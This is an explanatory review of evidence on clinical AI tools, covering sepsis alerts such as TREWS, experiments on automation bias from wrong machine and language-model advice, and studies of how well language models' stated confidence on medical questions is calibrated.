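Five Johns Hopkins hospitals use a sepsis model called the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS. When it issues an alert, a doctor or other prescriber opens a page in the record, reviews the reasons for the alert and enters whether the patient has sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) covers two years and 469,419 patient visits. TREWS flagged 31,591 visits and caught 82% of the sepsis cases. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and for 73% within three hours. These rates are very high given how often clinicians usually override alerts. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

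About 25% of the flagged patients had sepsis by the researchers' own definition, a PPV roughly twice that of Epic's first model at Michigan. Only about half of the patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed met that definition, so the 38% does not measure the model's accuracy.

*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone ordered antibiotics. After adjustment, patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the rest, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

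The TREWS study compared sepsis patients whose doctors confirmed the alert promptly with those whose doctors did not. Mortality was nearly a fifth lower in the first group, but the patients in the two groups may have differed from the start. All of them had an alert, so the comparison does not show how much TREWS itself reduced deaths.

In a hypothetical hospital, a sepsis alert fires for 100 patients with obvious sepsis, 10% of whom will die, and 100 with a confusing illness, 20% of whom will die. The alert has no effect on who dies. Doctors promptly confirm the alert for 80 of the obvious cases and 40 of the confusing ones. The prompt group then has 120 patients and 16 deaths (13.3%), and the late group has 80 patients and 14 deaths (17.5%). Prompt confirmation therefore appears to have cut the death rate by about a quarter.

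The Hopkins records suggest that something like this happened. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss a correct alert during evening and night shifts, and when the patient lacked the typical symptoms of sepsis or was more severely ill in other ways. They were slower to evaluate alerts when many others had fired in the previous 24 hours. A complicated illness or an overstretched department can raise the risk of death however clinicians respond to the alert. Adams, Henry and colleagues adjusted for measured differences such as severity, so the bias is probably smaller than in the example, but some may remain because records don't capture everything a doctor sees at the bedside.

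Antibiotic orders came 1.85 hours sooner when clinicians confirmed the alert promptly. Prompt confirmation may not have caused the difference, because a doctor who confirms sepsis has usually decided to treat it.

### What clinicians said about TREWS

Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals to find out why they used the system so much. None fully understood how the model worked, and some wrongly believed that it checked fixed limits like the older alert it had replaced. They trusted it anyway, because they had watched it get cases right, a colleague or department head had recommended it, or they had been able to question the developers and ask for changes.

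Clinicians interviewed about TREWS described it as a "second pair of eyes". It drew their attention to a patient, and they then made their own judgment, partly from information the software didn't have. "[The system] can't help you with what it can't see," one emergency doctor said. Nurses used it to decide which patients a doctor should see first. Some interviewees worried that colleagues would stop assessing patients themselves and defer to the tool.

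Much of this trust probably comes from the developers' decision, after early feedback from clinicians, to have TREWS alert only after a patient showed a sign of organ trouble. They wanted the doctor who went to the bedside to find something to confirm. The change shortened the warning time somewhat, but clinicians believed the alerts.

The interviews took place at one hospital where adoption was already high, and several of the researchers had helped build TREWS. Clinicians who had stopped using it may have had less to say or been less willing to say it.

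### Separating the response from the prediction

In each apparent success, a specific person or team had to respond, whether a remote nurse, a response team or the patient's own doctor. In all of them except CONCERN, the responder also had a fairly definite next step. But the kidney-injury alert had both, and it did not help. Escobar cites a randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues in which alerts went to a rapid response team. Patients went home sooner, but the alerts changed neither deaths nor intensive care admissions.

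Fewer false alerts may also have helped, though not every successful system had them. COMPOSER could abstain from making a prediction, and TREWS issued alerts only after visible signs appeared. Kaiser's score produced many false alerts, but remote nurses screened them out before they reached the ward. SCREEN's rule fired for about one patient in seven, and staff still acknowledged most of the alerts, perhaps because managers counted the acknowledgments. Escobar describes a hospital that automated a standard warning score without such arrangements. Frontline nurses largely ignored it, and outcomes did not change.

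Better prediction does not seem to be the main reason these alerts help. SCREEN added up three signs that any nurse can check, while Kaiser used a regression with laboratory results, vital signs and medical history, yet their adjusted reductions in deaths were almost the same (15% and 16%). The hospitals, patients and outcomes differ too much for this comparison to be conclusive. In the review by Zhang and colleagues, machine-learning alerts were associated with a relative risk of death of 0.56, compared with 0.73 for simple rules. But only four studies used machine learning, the confidence intervals overlap widely, and the one randomised trial among the four had 142 patients. Alerts that recommended a set of treatments were also associated with a lower relative risk than plain sepsis alerts (0.63 compared with 0.78), again with overlapping intervals.

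None of these studies can show how much the prediction contributed, because the comparison patients had neither the visible score nor the response tied to it. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author of the New Jersey study, credits "the partnership around the algorithm" for the lower death rate. He may be right, but the study can't show that. A trial could test the idea by randomising wards to three groups. The first would carry on as usual. In the second, a response nurse would visit the patients who most worried the ward staff. In the third, the same nurse would visit the same number of patients, chosen by the score. If the second and third groups did equally well, the hospital could use the nurse without the model.

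## Experiments with wrong machine advice

Hospital records rarely show what happens when a clinician believes a wrong prediction, because nobody knows at the time which predictions are wrong. Researchers study this by preparing cases with known answers, attaching wrong advice to some of the cases, and asking clinicians for a diagnosis or treatment. If other clinicians see the same cases without the wrong advice, the difference between the two groups' answers is the effect of the error.

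The method leaves out much of ordinary practice. A mistake harms nobody, so participants may take less care than they would on a ward. They also have no other patients waiting, so they may have more time to check. And the advice is wrong unusually often, in a quarter to a half of the cases in most of these experiments. Participants who notice several errors may become suspicious, and the experiment would then understate how readily they accept a rare error from a tool they trust. But frequent errors make a tool look more harmful overall than it would be in use. The results are therefore better evidence of how a single error affects a decision than of whether a tool helps or harms overall.

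### Wrong readings of electrocardiograms

Many electrocardiographs print a computer's reading of the heart tracing. Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), in *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error*, asked 30 internal medicine residents to interpret ten tracings with and without these readings. A correct reading raised the share of findings that residents got right from about 53% to 68%. When the reading was wrong, residents agreed with it about 68% of the time if they saw it, and gave the same wrong answer about 35% of the time if they didn't, presumably because a tracing that confuses the software is often hard for people too. So the computer was responsible for only about half of the agreement, which the experiment could not have shown without the residents' unaided answers.

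Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, asked 105 residents to read a short case, interpret the electrocardiogram and choose a treatment. The computer's wrong interpretation raised the share who chose the wrong treatment from 10% to 30%, although it made no difference to how residents interpreted the tracing.

Similar errors also affect real patients. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined 988 primary care patients in one Swedish region whose electrocardiograph had reported one of these two abnormal heart rhythms. The report was wrong for 89 of them. Doctors left 36 of the errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received blood thinners they did not need.

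### Wrong advice and the reader's experience

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to the standard BI-RADS categories, which run from normal to highly suspicious. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

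Two other experiments compared readers by experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without AI marks, some of which were false. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents read descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk given as a percentage and a short interpretation.

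| What the figures show | Least experienced | Moderately experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: correct category, with right and wrong suggestions | 80%, 20% | 81%, 25% | 82%, 46% |
| Aneurysm study: scan rated normal, without and with a false AI mark | 63%, 23% | 60%, 47% | 63%, 63% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: correct management, with right and wrong risk estimates | 77%, 45% | no such group | 91%, 89% |

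Experience helped in all three experiments, but it did not fully protect the most experienced mammogram readers from wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues had no unaided readings for comparison, so some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read. Still, readers at every experience level scored about 80% when the suggestion was right. Beginners would not normally match experts, so they were probably relying heavily on the system's correct suggestions too.

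Records from practice show a less regular pattern. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* covers 159,630 tracings and reports that physicians changed about 30% of the computer's readings. Those with less than 15 years' experience changed 25%, those with 16 to 23 years changed 42%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28%. However, the study counts changes, and some of them may have replaced a correct reading with a wrong one.

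Dratsch has suggested that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). But a wrong probability can also mislead. In the study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, the wrong estimates differed from the right ones by a median of 41 percentage points. For cancers, early-stage residents chose the correct management 92% of the time with the right estimate and 48% with the wrong one. They gave the wrong estimates a median confidence of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the right ones. The study had only ten residents at each level, and they read descriptions instead of images, so they had less evidence of their own to check the estimates against.

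### Biased advice with an explanation

A common proposal is for software to explain each prediction so that clinicians can spot bad reasoning. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. Each participant saw predictions from a standard model in some cases and from a systematically biased model in others. For about half of the participants, the software also highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

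Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations. The explanations therefore recovered 2.3 points of the loss, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the highlighting showed the biased models using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so clinicians had the information they needed to reject the predictions.

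This experiment measured unaided accuracy, so we can roughly estimate how much bias would cancel a model's benefit. Without explanations, a reasonably accurate model raises accuracy by 2.9 points and a biased one lowers it by 11.3. If x is the share of patients for whom the model is biased, the gain and loss cancel when 2.9(1 − x) = 11.3x, or x = 0.20, so a model this helpful would do more harm than good if it were biased for more than about one patient in five.

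### The Qazi trial of ChatGPT

A language model can give wrong advice about almost any case in ordinary sentences. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested how such advice affected 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

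The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult conventional references and recommendations from ChatGPT running GPT-4o. The recommendations were unaltered for 22 doctors, but for the other 22 the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six. NEJM Clinician, a publication that summarises research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

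The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), describes the scoring. For each case, a doctor listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Reviewers awarded points for each part without knowing which group the doctor was in.

Doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). Scores for the single most likely diagnosis were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. These averages appear to cover all six cases, only three of which had errors in the advice. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points.

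This is a large effect in doctors who had learned to look for such errors and did not have to use the model. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it does not show whether the training helped. A 2026 follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, added confidence cues to a similar task.

Every doctor in the trial had access to advice from the model, so the 14-point difference may reflect both harm from wrong advice and help from correct advice in the comparison group. If unaided doctors would have scored 80%, for example, the flawed set of recommendations lowered scores by about 7 points and the unaltered set raised them by about 5. If unaided doctors would have scored 73%, the flawed set did no net harm, and the whole difference came from the unaltered set improving the comparison group's scores.

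### Would wrong advice from a person do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a different objection, that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A mistaken referral letter or a colleague's confident opinion might have lowered the scores just as much. If so, the trial measured the harm of bad information, and calling it automation bias wrongly implies that the doctors were more easily misled because the advice came from a machine.

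The objection that a colleague could have misled the doctor just as easily matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the danger. Wrong machine advice can harm patients either way, and a language model can repeat an error to thousands of doctors. Warnings about AI should help if doctors place too much trust in machines specifically. If they trust any plausible advice, hospitals would do better to reduce the errors or have doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the advice.

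To settle the matter, a trial would need a group that receives the same wrong recommendations, word for word, attributed to a senior colleague. If this group did as badly as the ChatGPT group, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right. Another group with no advice would show how much each kind of advice changed doctors' performance.

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians eight chest X-rays each, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some participants were told it came from an AI system and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist. Inaccurate advice sharply reduced diagnostic accuracy under both labels, with no significant difference between them. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, but the label did not significantly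 affect their diagnoses, so a survey of their opinions would have given the wrong impression of their behaviour.

This supports the objection, though not conclusively. Among the physicians who were not radiologists, the comparison between labels had a p-value of 0.08, so a modest difference is still possible. In a later study that used only correct advice, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, accuracy was higher when the advice was labeled as coming from AI. So the label can matter in some conditions, and nobody has yet compared the labels using a language model's full written reasoning.

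Gaube and colleagues also found wide differences between individuals. Among the physicians who were not radiologists, 42% gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, and 17% were right both times. For radiologists, both figures were 28%. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who would be misled.

### When 223 physicians could see the results

In the experiments described so far, participants did not learn whether the advice had been right. A doctor who uses a tool every day might learn this from patients' outcomes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments, with 105 physicians in the first and 118 in the second.

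Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. In fact, both kinds of patient responded identically. The physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

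| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with and without the drug | 70%, 20% | 70%, 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Correct effectiveness rating for both kinds | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 70 | 68 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51 | 47 |

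In the first experiment the drug worked, but the average physician withheld it from about 13 of the 30 patients falsely labeled "low sensitivity", and about 7 of those 13 needed it to recover. In the second experiment the drug did nothing, but the physicians still gave it to most of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" and rated it as fairly effective.

The rating for "highly sensitive" patients was about 70 in both experiments, although the drug's true effect was 50 points in one and zero in the other. About 70% of treated patients recovered in both, so the physicians may have been reporting how often patients recovered after taking the drug, without comparing them with untreated patients. This is an old problem in medicine and can occur without machine advice.

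Sixty patients also provide fairly weak evidence. In the second experiment, a typical physician treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated. With groups that small, chance can easily produce a difference of 20 percentage points in recovery. A careful physician could not have been certain that the drug was useless, but could have seen that a rating of 68 was much too high.

The physicians knew nothing about the disease except the AI's label, so following it was reasonable at first. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to a system may be sensible then, but they argue that the recoveries should have changed the physicians' minds about the drug. In the first experiment, physicians rated the classification's reliability at 3.7 out of 5 on average, and their ratings had no detectable relation to how they treated patients. The second experiment did not collect reliability ratings.

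Like the Qazi trial, these experiments had no group that saw the same labels from another source. However, in an earlier study that Vinas and colleagues cite, members of the public followed a false classification in much the same way, even though the instructions did not present it as the work of AI. This is another reason to think that much of the effect is not specific to machines.

### How clinicians can ignore alerts and accept wrong advice

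Clinicians override most drug alerts, but in these experiments they often accept wrong advice. Doctors can also differ in how much they rely on the same machine. In *Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, a 2026 interview study, one doctor never looked at the computer's reading, while others worried that inexperienced colleagues relied on it too much.

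Under-reliance, or failing to use good advice, also occurs with language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised physicians to diagnose cases with GPT-4 or with conventional resources only. Odabashian reports in *The Doctors Were Fine. The AI Was Excellent* that physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians. Many of the physicians given GPT-4 must therefore have had access to a better answer than the one they gave.

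One experiment seems to have found both problems in the same readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on ten readers who judged 60 mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. For cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. The share of normal mammograms with false marks that they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. They apparently took the absence of a mark to mean there was no cancer, but dismissed many of the marks that did appear. The marks carried scores, and low scores may have reassured the readers. On one normal mammogram, where the marks had scores of 35% and 10%, six of the ten readers saw something suspicious without the tool and two did with it. But both changes would also appear if the readers had become less willing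 to call women back in the second round.

The way advice arrives may explain part of the contrast. An alert interrupts a clinician, who can return to work soonest by dismissing it. A doctor who consults a language model already has a question, and accepting the answer is the quickest way to settle it. The same wish to get on with the work could therefore lead to overrides in one case and automation bias in the other. None of these experiments tested this by giving one group advice automatically and another group the same advice on request. Gaube and colleagues called for such a comparison and thought that advice on request might reduce over-reliance, because people often discount advice when they can choose whether to take it. The doctors in Qazi's study could choose, and the errors still lowered their scores, but the study had no group that received the advice unasked.

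How often the machine is right probably matters as well. Epic's first sepsis alert was correct for about 12% of the patients it flagged at Michigan, whereas the Swedish electrocardiographs were correct in 91% of their reports of the two abnormal rhythms. A clinician who always goes with whichever possibility is more likely will ignore the alert and accept the report. Suppose a doctor who is right in 70 of 100 cases starts following a system that is right in 90. The doctor's errors fall from 30 to 10, and the remaining 10 all come from following the system. Those 10 would count as automation bias in an experiment, even though following the system reduced the total number of errors by 20.

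In laboratory experiments, most people responded to alarms at a rate that matched the share that were true. Experiments with clinicians have not varied how often the advice is wrong, so they can't show whether clinicians adjust in the same way. The physicians in Vinas's study did not adjust enough to a classification that had no value. Their task may have been harder than judging alarms, because an alarm is clearly false once the patient proves to be well, while one patient's recovery is little evidence of whether a label was right.

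The last difference is between a bare number and a fluent argument. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, calls it plausible that confident prose worsens automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. Some related evidence comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, in which Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomised 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 difficult cases with no help or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4.

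| GPT-4's answer | Average length | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no help | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 63 words | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 209 words | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63% to 80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | +12.2 points | 30% |

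The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was right or wrong. The list of five diagnoses misled radiologists most, even though the correct diagnosis was further down the list in three of its seven wrong cases. The step-by-step reasoning misled them no more than the short answer did, which suggests that fluent argument is not what persuades people.

These percentages come from very few cases. GPT-4 was wrong on five cases with the short answer, seven with the list and four with step-by-step reasoning, and these were not all the same cases. The percentages also include wrong diagnoses that radiologists would have reached unaided, a problem that Tsai's unaided readings also exposed. The physicians in the study by Vinas and colleagues followed a label of a few words, so doctors can be misled without an argument. No one has tested whether adding an argument misleads doctors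 more often. That would require giving one group a wrong diagnosis as a bare probability and another group the same diagnosis with a persuasive case for it.

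## Measurements of language models' stated confidence

A probability attached to a diagnosis helps a doctor avoid acting on a wrong diagnosis only if it tends to be lower when the diagnosis is wrong. Most tests of whether this holds for language models use medical exam questions, because exams come with an answer key.

### Four ways to get a confidence from a model

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each one. When it answers a multiple-choice question with the letter B, the probability of the token "B" can serve as its confidence. Getting this number takes almost no extra computation, but the vendor has to release it, and Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, could not get it for GPT-5. In free text, the probability also depends on wording. If a model gives "heart attack"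 a 50% probability and "myocardial infarction" 40%, it has given 90% to the same diagnosis, but if it prints "heart attack", the probability of that phrase is only 50%.

A model can also state its confidence, as a percentage or in a phrase such as "probably". This takes a few extra words and works with any model, but models tend to give the same few numbers. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. The models gave multiples of five, mostly above 80, whether or not their answers were right.

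Another method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement would have exposed the guessing. The method fails when a model has learned a false fact and repeats it every time, and ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one. In free text, somebody also has to decide whether two differently worded answers agree. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that sampling was better calibrated than stated confidence on questions about medical images. Rewording the prompt did not reliably improve either, except that stated confidence did better when the prompt asked for several candidate answers.

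Finally, a user can ask several different models. This could catch an error peculiar to one of them, but models that learned from similar text may share the same mistake, and the user pays for every model. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) questioned a medical image model in several rounds and had other expert models evaluate its answers. Both steps helped bring the model's confidence closer to its accuracy. This is only indirect evidence about agreement between models, because the procedure is more elaborate than counting how many agree.

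### Expected calibration error

Researchers usually summarise calibration as expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the answers into groups by confidence, often ten groups of equal width, and find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

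Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 55 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05. Each group holds half of the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125.

A model can have a low ECE even if its stated confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The model in the example got 125 of 200 answers right. If it had stated 62.5% confidence every time, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use that number to decide which answers to check. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, which here measures how well the confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

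ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. A model that is always right and always gives 90% confidence has an ECE of 0.10 but makes no mistakes. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) is therefore wrong to state that an ECE of 0.10 means confidently wrong recommendations in at least one decision in ten.

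### Results on medical exam questions

The stated confidence of 2024 models was a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. Bentegeac and colleagues tested models on 2,522 questions from the American medical licensing exam. The AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini, the smallest model, to 0.70 for GPT-4o. Token probability had a higher AUROC for every model, ranging from 0.71 to 0.87.

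The difference would matter to a doctor deciding which answers to check. GPT-4o got 89% of the questions right, which leaves about 11 errors in every 100 answers. A doctor who checked every answer with stated confidence below the best cut-off would check about 38 answers in 100 and find 8 of the 11 errors. With token probability, the doctor would check about 28 and find nearly 10. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-offs using the same questions they tested them on.

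The advantage of token probability also depends on how researchers calculate it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept five small open models' answers to general-knowledge questions fixed and changed only the text that came before the answer when they calculated its probability. After the bare question, token probability had an average AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. After the prompt that had produced the answer, it rose to 0.76. Bentegeac and colleagues took the probability from the reply that contained the answer, which corresponds to the second condition. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves and asked only for a confidence, the models gave plausible wrong answers almost the same confidence as correct ones.

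Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, tested 12 models on 655 exam questions, each in three wordings. Average confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. GPT-4o's confidence averaged 63%, although it got 74% of answers right. In the study by Tahermazandarani and colleagues, the same model averaged 91% confidence and got 78% right. The two studies used different questions and also asked for confidence in different ways. Omar and colleagues had each model divide 100% among the four options, while Tahermazandarani and colleagues asked for one number for the chosen answer. Changing how confidence is requested may therefore be enough to turn an overconfident model into an underconfident one.

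Three studies from 2026 include newer models. Boie and colleagues and Tahermazandarani and colleagues used MedMCQA, a bank of Indian medical entrance exam questions. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) used MetaMedQA, a test in which some questions have no correct option.

| Model | Test | Answers right | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MedMCQA, 2,000 questions | 88.6% | 0.060 |
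| GPT-5 | MedMCQA, 2,000 questions | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | MedMCQA, 2,000 questions | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | MedMCQA, 2,000 questions | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5 | MedMCQA, 500 questions | 82.8% | 0.040 |
| GPT-4o | MedMCQA, 500 questions | 78.4% | 0.119 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | MedMCQA, 500 questions | 75.0% | 0.171 |
| Mistral-7B | MedMCQA, 500 questions | 49.8% | 0.489 |
| GPT-5.5 | MetaMedQA, 1,373 questions | 84.9% | 0.062 |
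| GPT-4.1 nano | MetaMedQA, 1,373 questions | 56.4% | 0.276 |

The larger and newer models are better calibrated. Mistral-7B's stated confidence averaged 99%, but it was right half the time, whereas GPT-5's averaged 81% and it was right 83% of the time. GPT-5.5's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.58 for GPT-4.1 nano. GPT-5.5 was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 91%, and its confidence was high even when it was wrong. It is the newest model in the table, but OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so these figures do not describe the models people use now.

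The more accurate model wasn't always better calibrated. Gemini 2.5 got more questions right than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but had a larger calibration error. Calibration also varied by subject. Averaged across the six models that Boie and colleagues tested, expected calibration error was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Each specialty had only 100 questions, and a perfectly calibrated model that stated 90% for all of them would still show an average gap of about 0.024 between confidence and accuracy by chance. The best results are therefore close to the lowest error the test could be expected to show, but chance can't explain an average of 0.141. The researchers did not control for difficulty, so the preventive medicine questions may have been harder or more open to dispute.

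People are also overconfident. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* compared models with human participants in five studies and found that their confidence judgments were about equally accurate. The models did not consistently revise their estimates after doing a task, so it is risky to rely on a model's estimate of how well it has just performed.

### Questions with no right answer on the list

Well-calibrated confidence is of limited use if the model always answers anyway. Griot and colleagues, who created the MetaMedQA test, argued in 2025 that language models lack the metacognition, or awareness of what they know, that reliable medical reasoning requires. Later results on the test suggest that this claim is now too strong. When the correct option was missing, GPT-4.1 nano recognised this 19% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 68% of the time. For questions with no knowable answer, the figures were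 26% and 56%. GPT-4.1 nano is a very small model, so the comparison mixes the effects of size and generation. GPT-5.5 also still often missed both kinds of problem.

In a similar experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option in 500 questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose that option 38% of the time and GPT-5 chose it 19% of the time. But GPT-5's stated confidence was a better warning than GPT-4o's. Its average fell from 81% to 69%, and it gave a wrong answer with more than 80% confidence on 19% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o.

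The replacement option was not quite true, however, because the question still contained enough information and only the correct answer was missing. A model that worked out the correct diagnosis and did not find it on the list might reasonably have picked the closest alternative. Offering "none of these" would have made the test fairer.

The same researchers added warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete, and the models' confidence barely changed. They count this as a failure to recognise uncertainty, but the questions were the same and accuracy hardly changed either, so a well-calibrated model should have kept about the same confidence.

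### When the answer is free text

Outside exams, a model has no list of four options to choose from, so someone has to judge whether its free-text diagnosis is right, for example when it writes "lower respiratory tract infection" and the reference diagnosis is pneumonia. Suppose a model gives 100 diagnoses at 80% confidence. A lenient grader accepts 80 of them and finds perfect calibration, while a strict one accepts 65 and finds a gap of 0.15. The model's output is the same in both cases, so the calibration error measured on free text depends partly on how strict the grader is.

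*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 ways of estimating confidence in free-text diagnoses. The 583 cases came from simulated patients, real conversations between doctors and patients, and exam questions with the answer options removed. The model diagnosed each case after seeing 1% of it, then 20%, and so on up to the full case. A good method should give low confidence when the model has seen little and higher confidence as accuracy improves.

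No type of method was best on every dataset. Some forms of stated confidence did better on the two sets of conversations but were markedly worse than token probability and repeated sampling on the exam cases. Ren and colleagues suggest that specialised medical terms distort token probabilities, and that agreement among samples is unstable because some diagnoses are more common than others. They also point out that a diagnosis can fit everything known about a patient and still be premature if other diseases fit equally well.

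Their own method, MedConf, is meant to measure this. The model makes a provisional diagnosis, retrieves reference material on that disease and lists the symptoms to expect. It then marks which of the patient's details support or contradict the diagnosis and which are missing, and combines these into a score. With Llama 3.1 on the simulated patients, MedConf's AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 other methods. Ren and colleagues report that it also outperformed the best existing methods on all three sets of cases, which is a harder test than beating an average that includes weak methods.

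*Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026) reports a related weakness in several models tested on 29 written cases. The models usually reached the right final diagnosis but were poor at producing and maintaining a list of alternatives. A doctor who reads "85%" beside a diagnosis would want to know which other diagnoses account for the remaining 15%.

### How training can damage calibration

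A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. For each token, training penalizes the model more heavily the lower the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the model's high probabilities were systematically too high, lowering them would reduce the penalty, so this stage tends to correct them. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after this stage and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely.

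Good calibration after the first stage of training doesn't prevent errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. It could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but later training often discourages this.

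One likely reason is preference training, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If raters who can't tell which answer is right choose the more confident one, the model's answers become more confident without becoming more accurate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists this among the causes of overconfidence. The GPT-4 charts can't confirm it, because they don't separate the effect of raters' preference for confidence from the effects of everything else in the later training.

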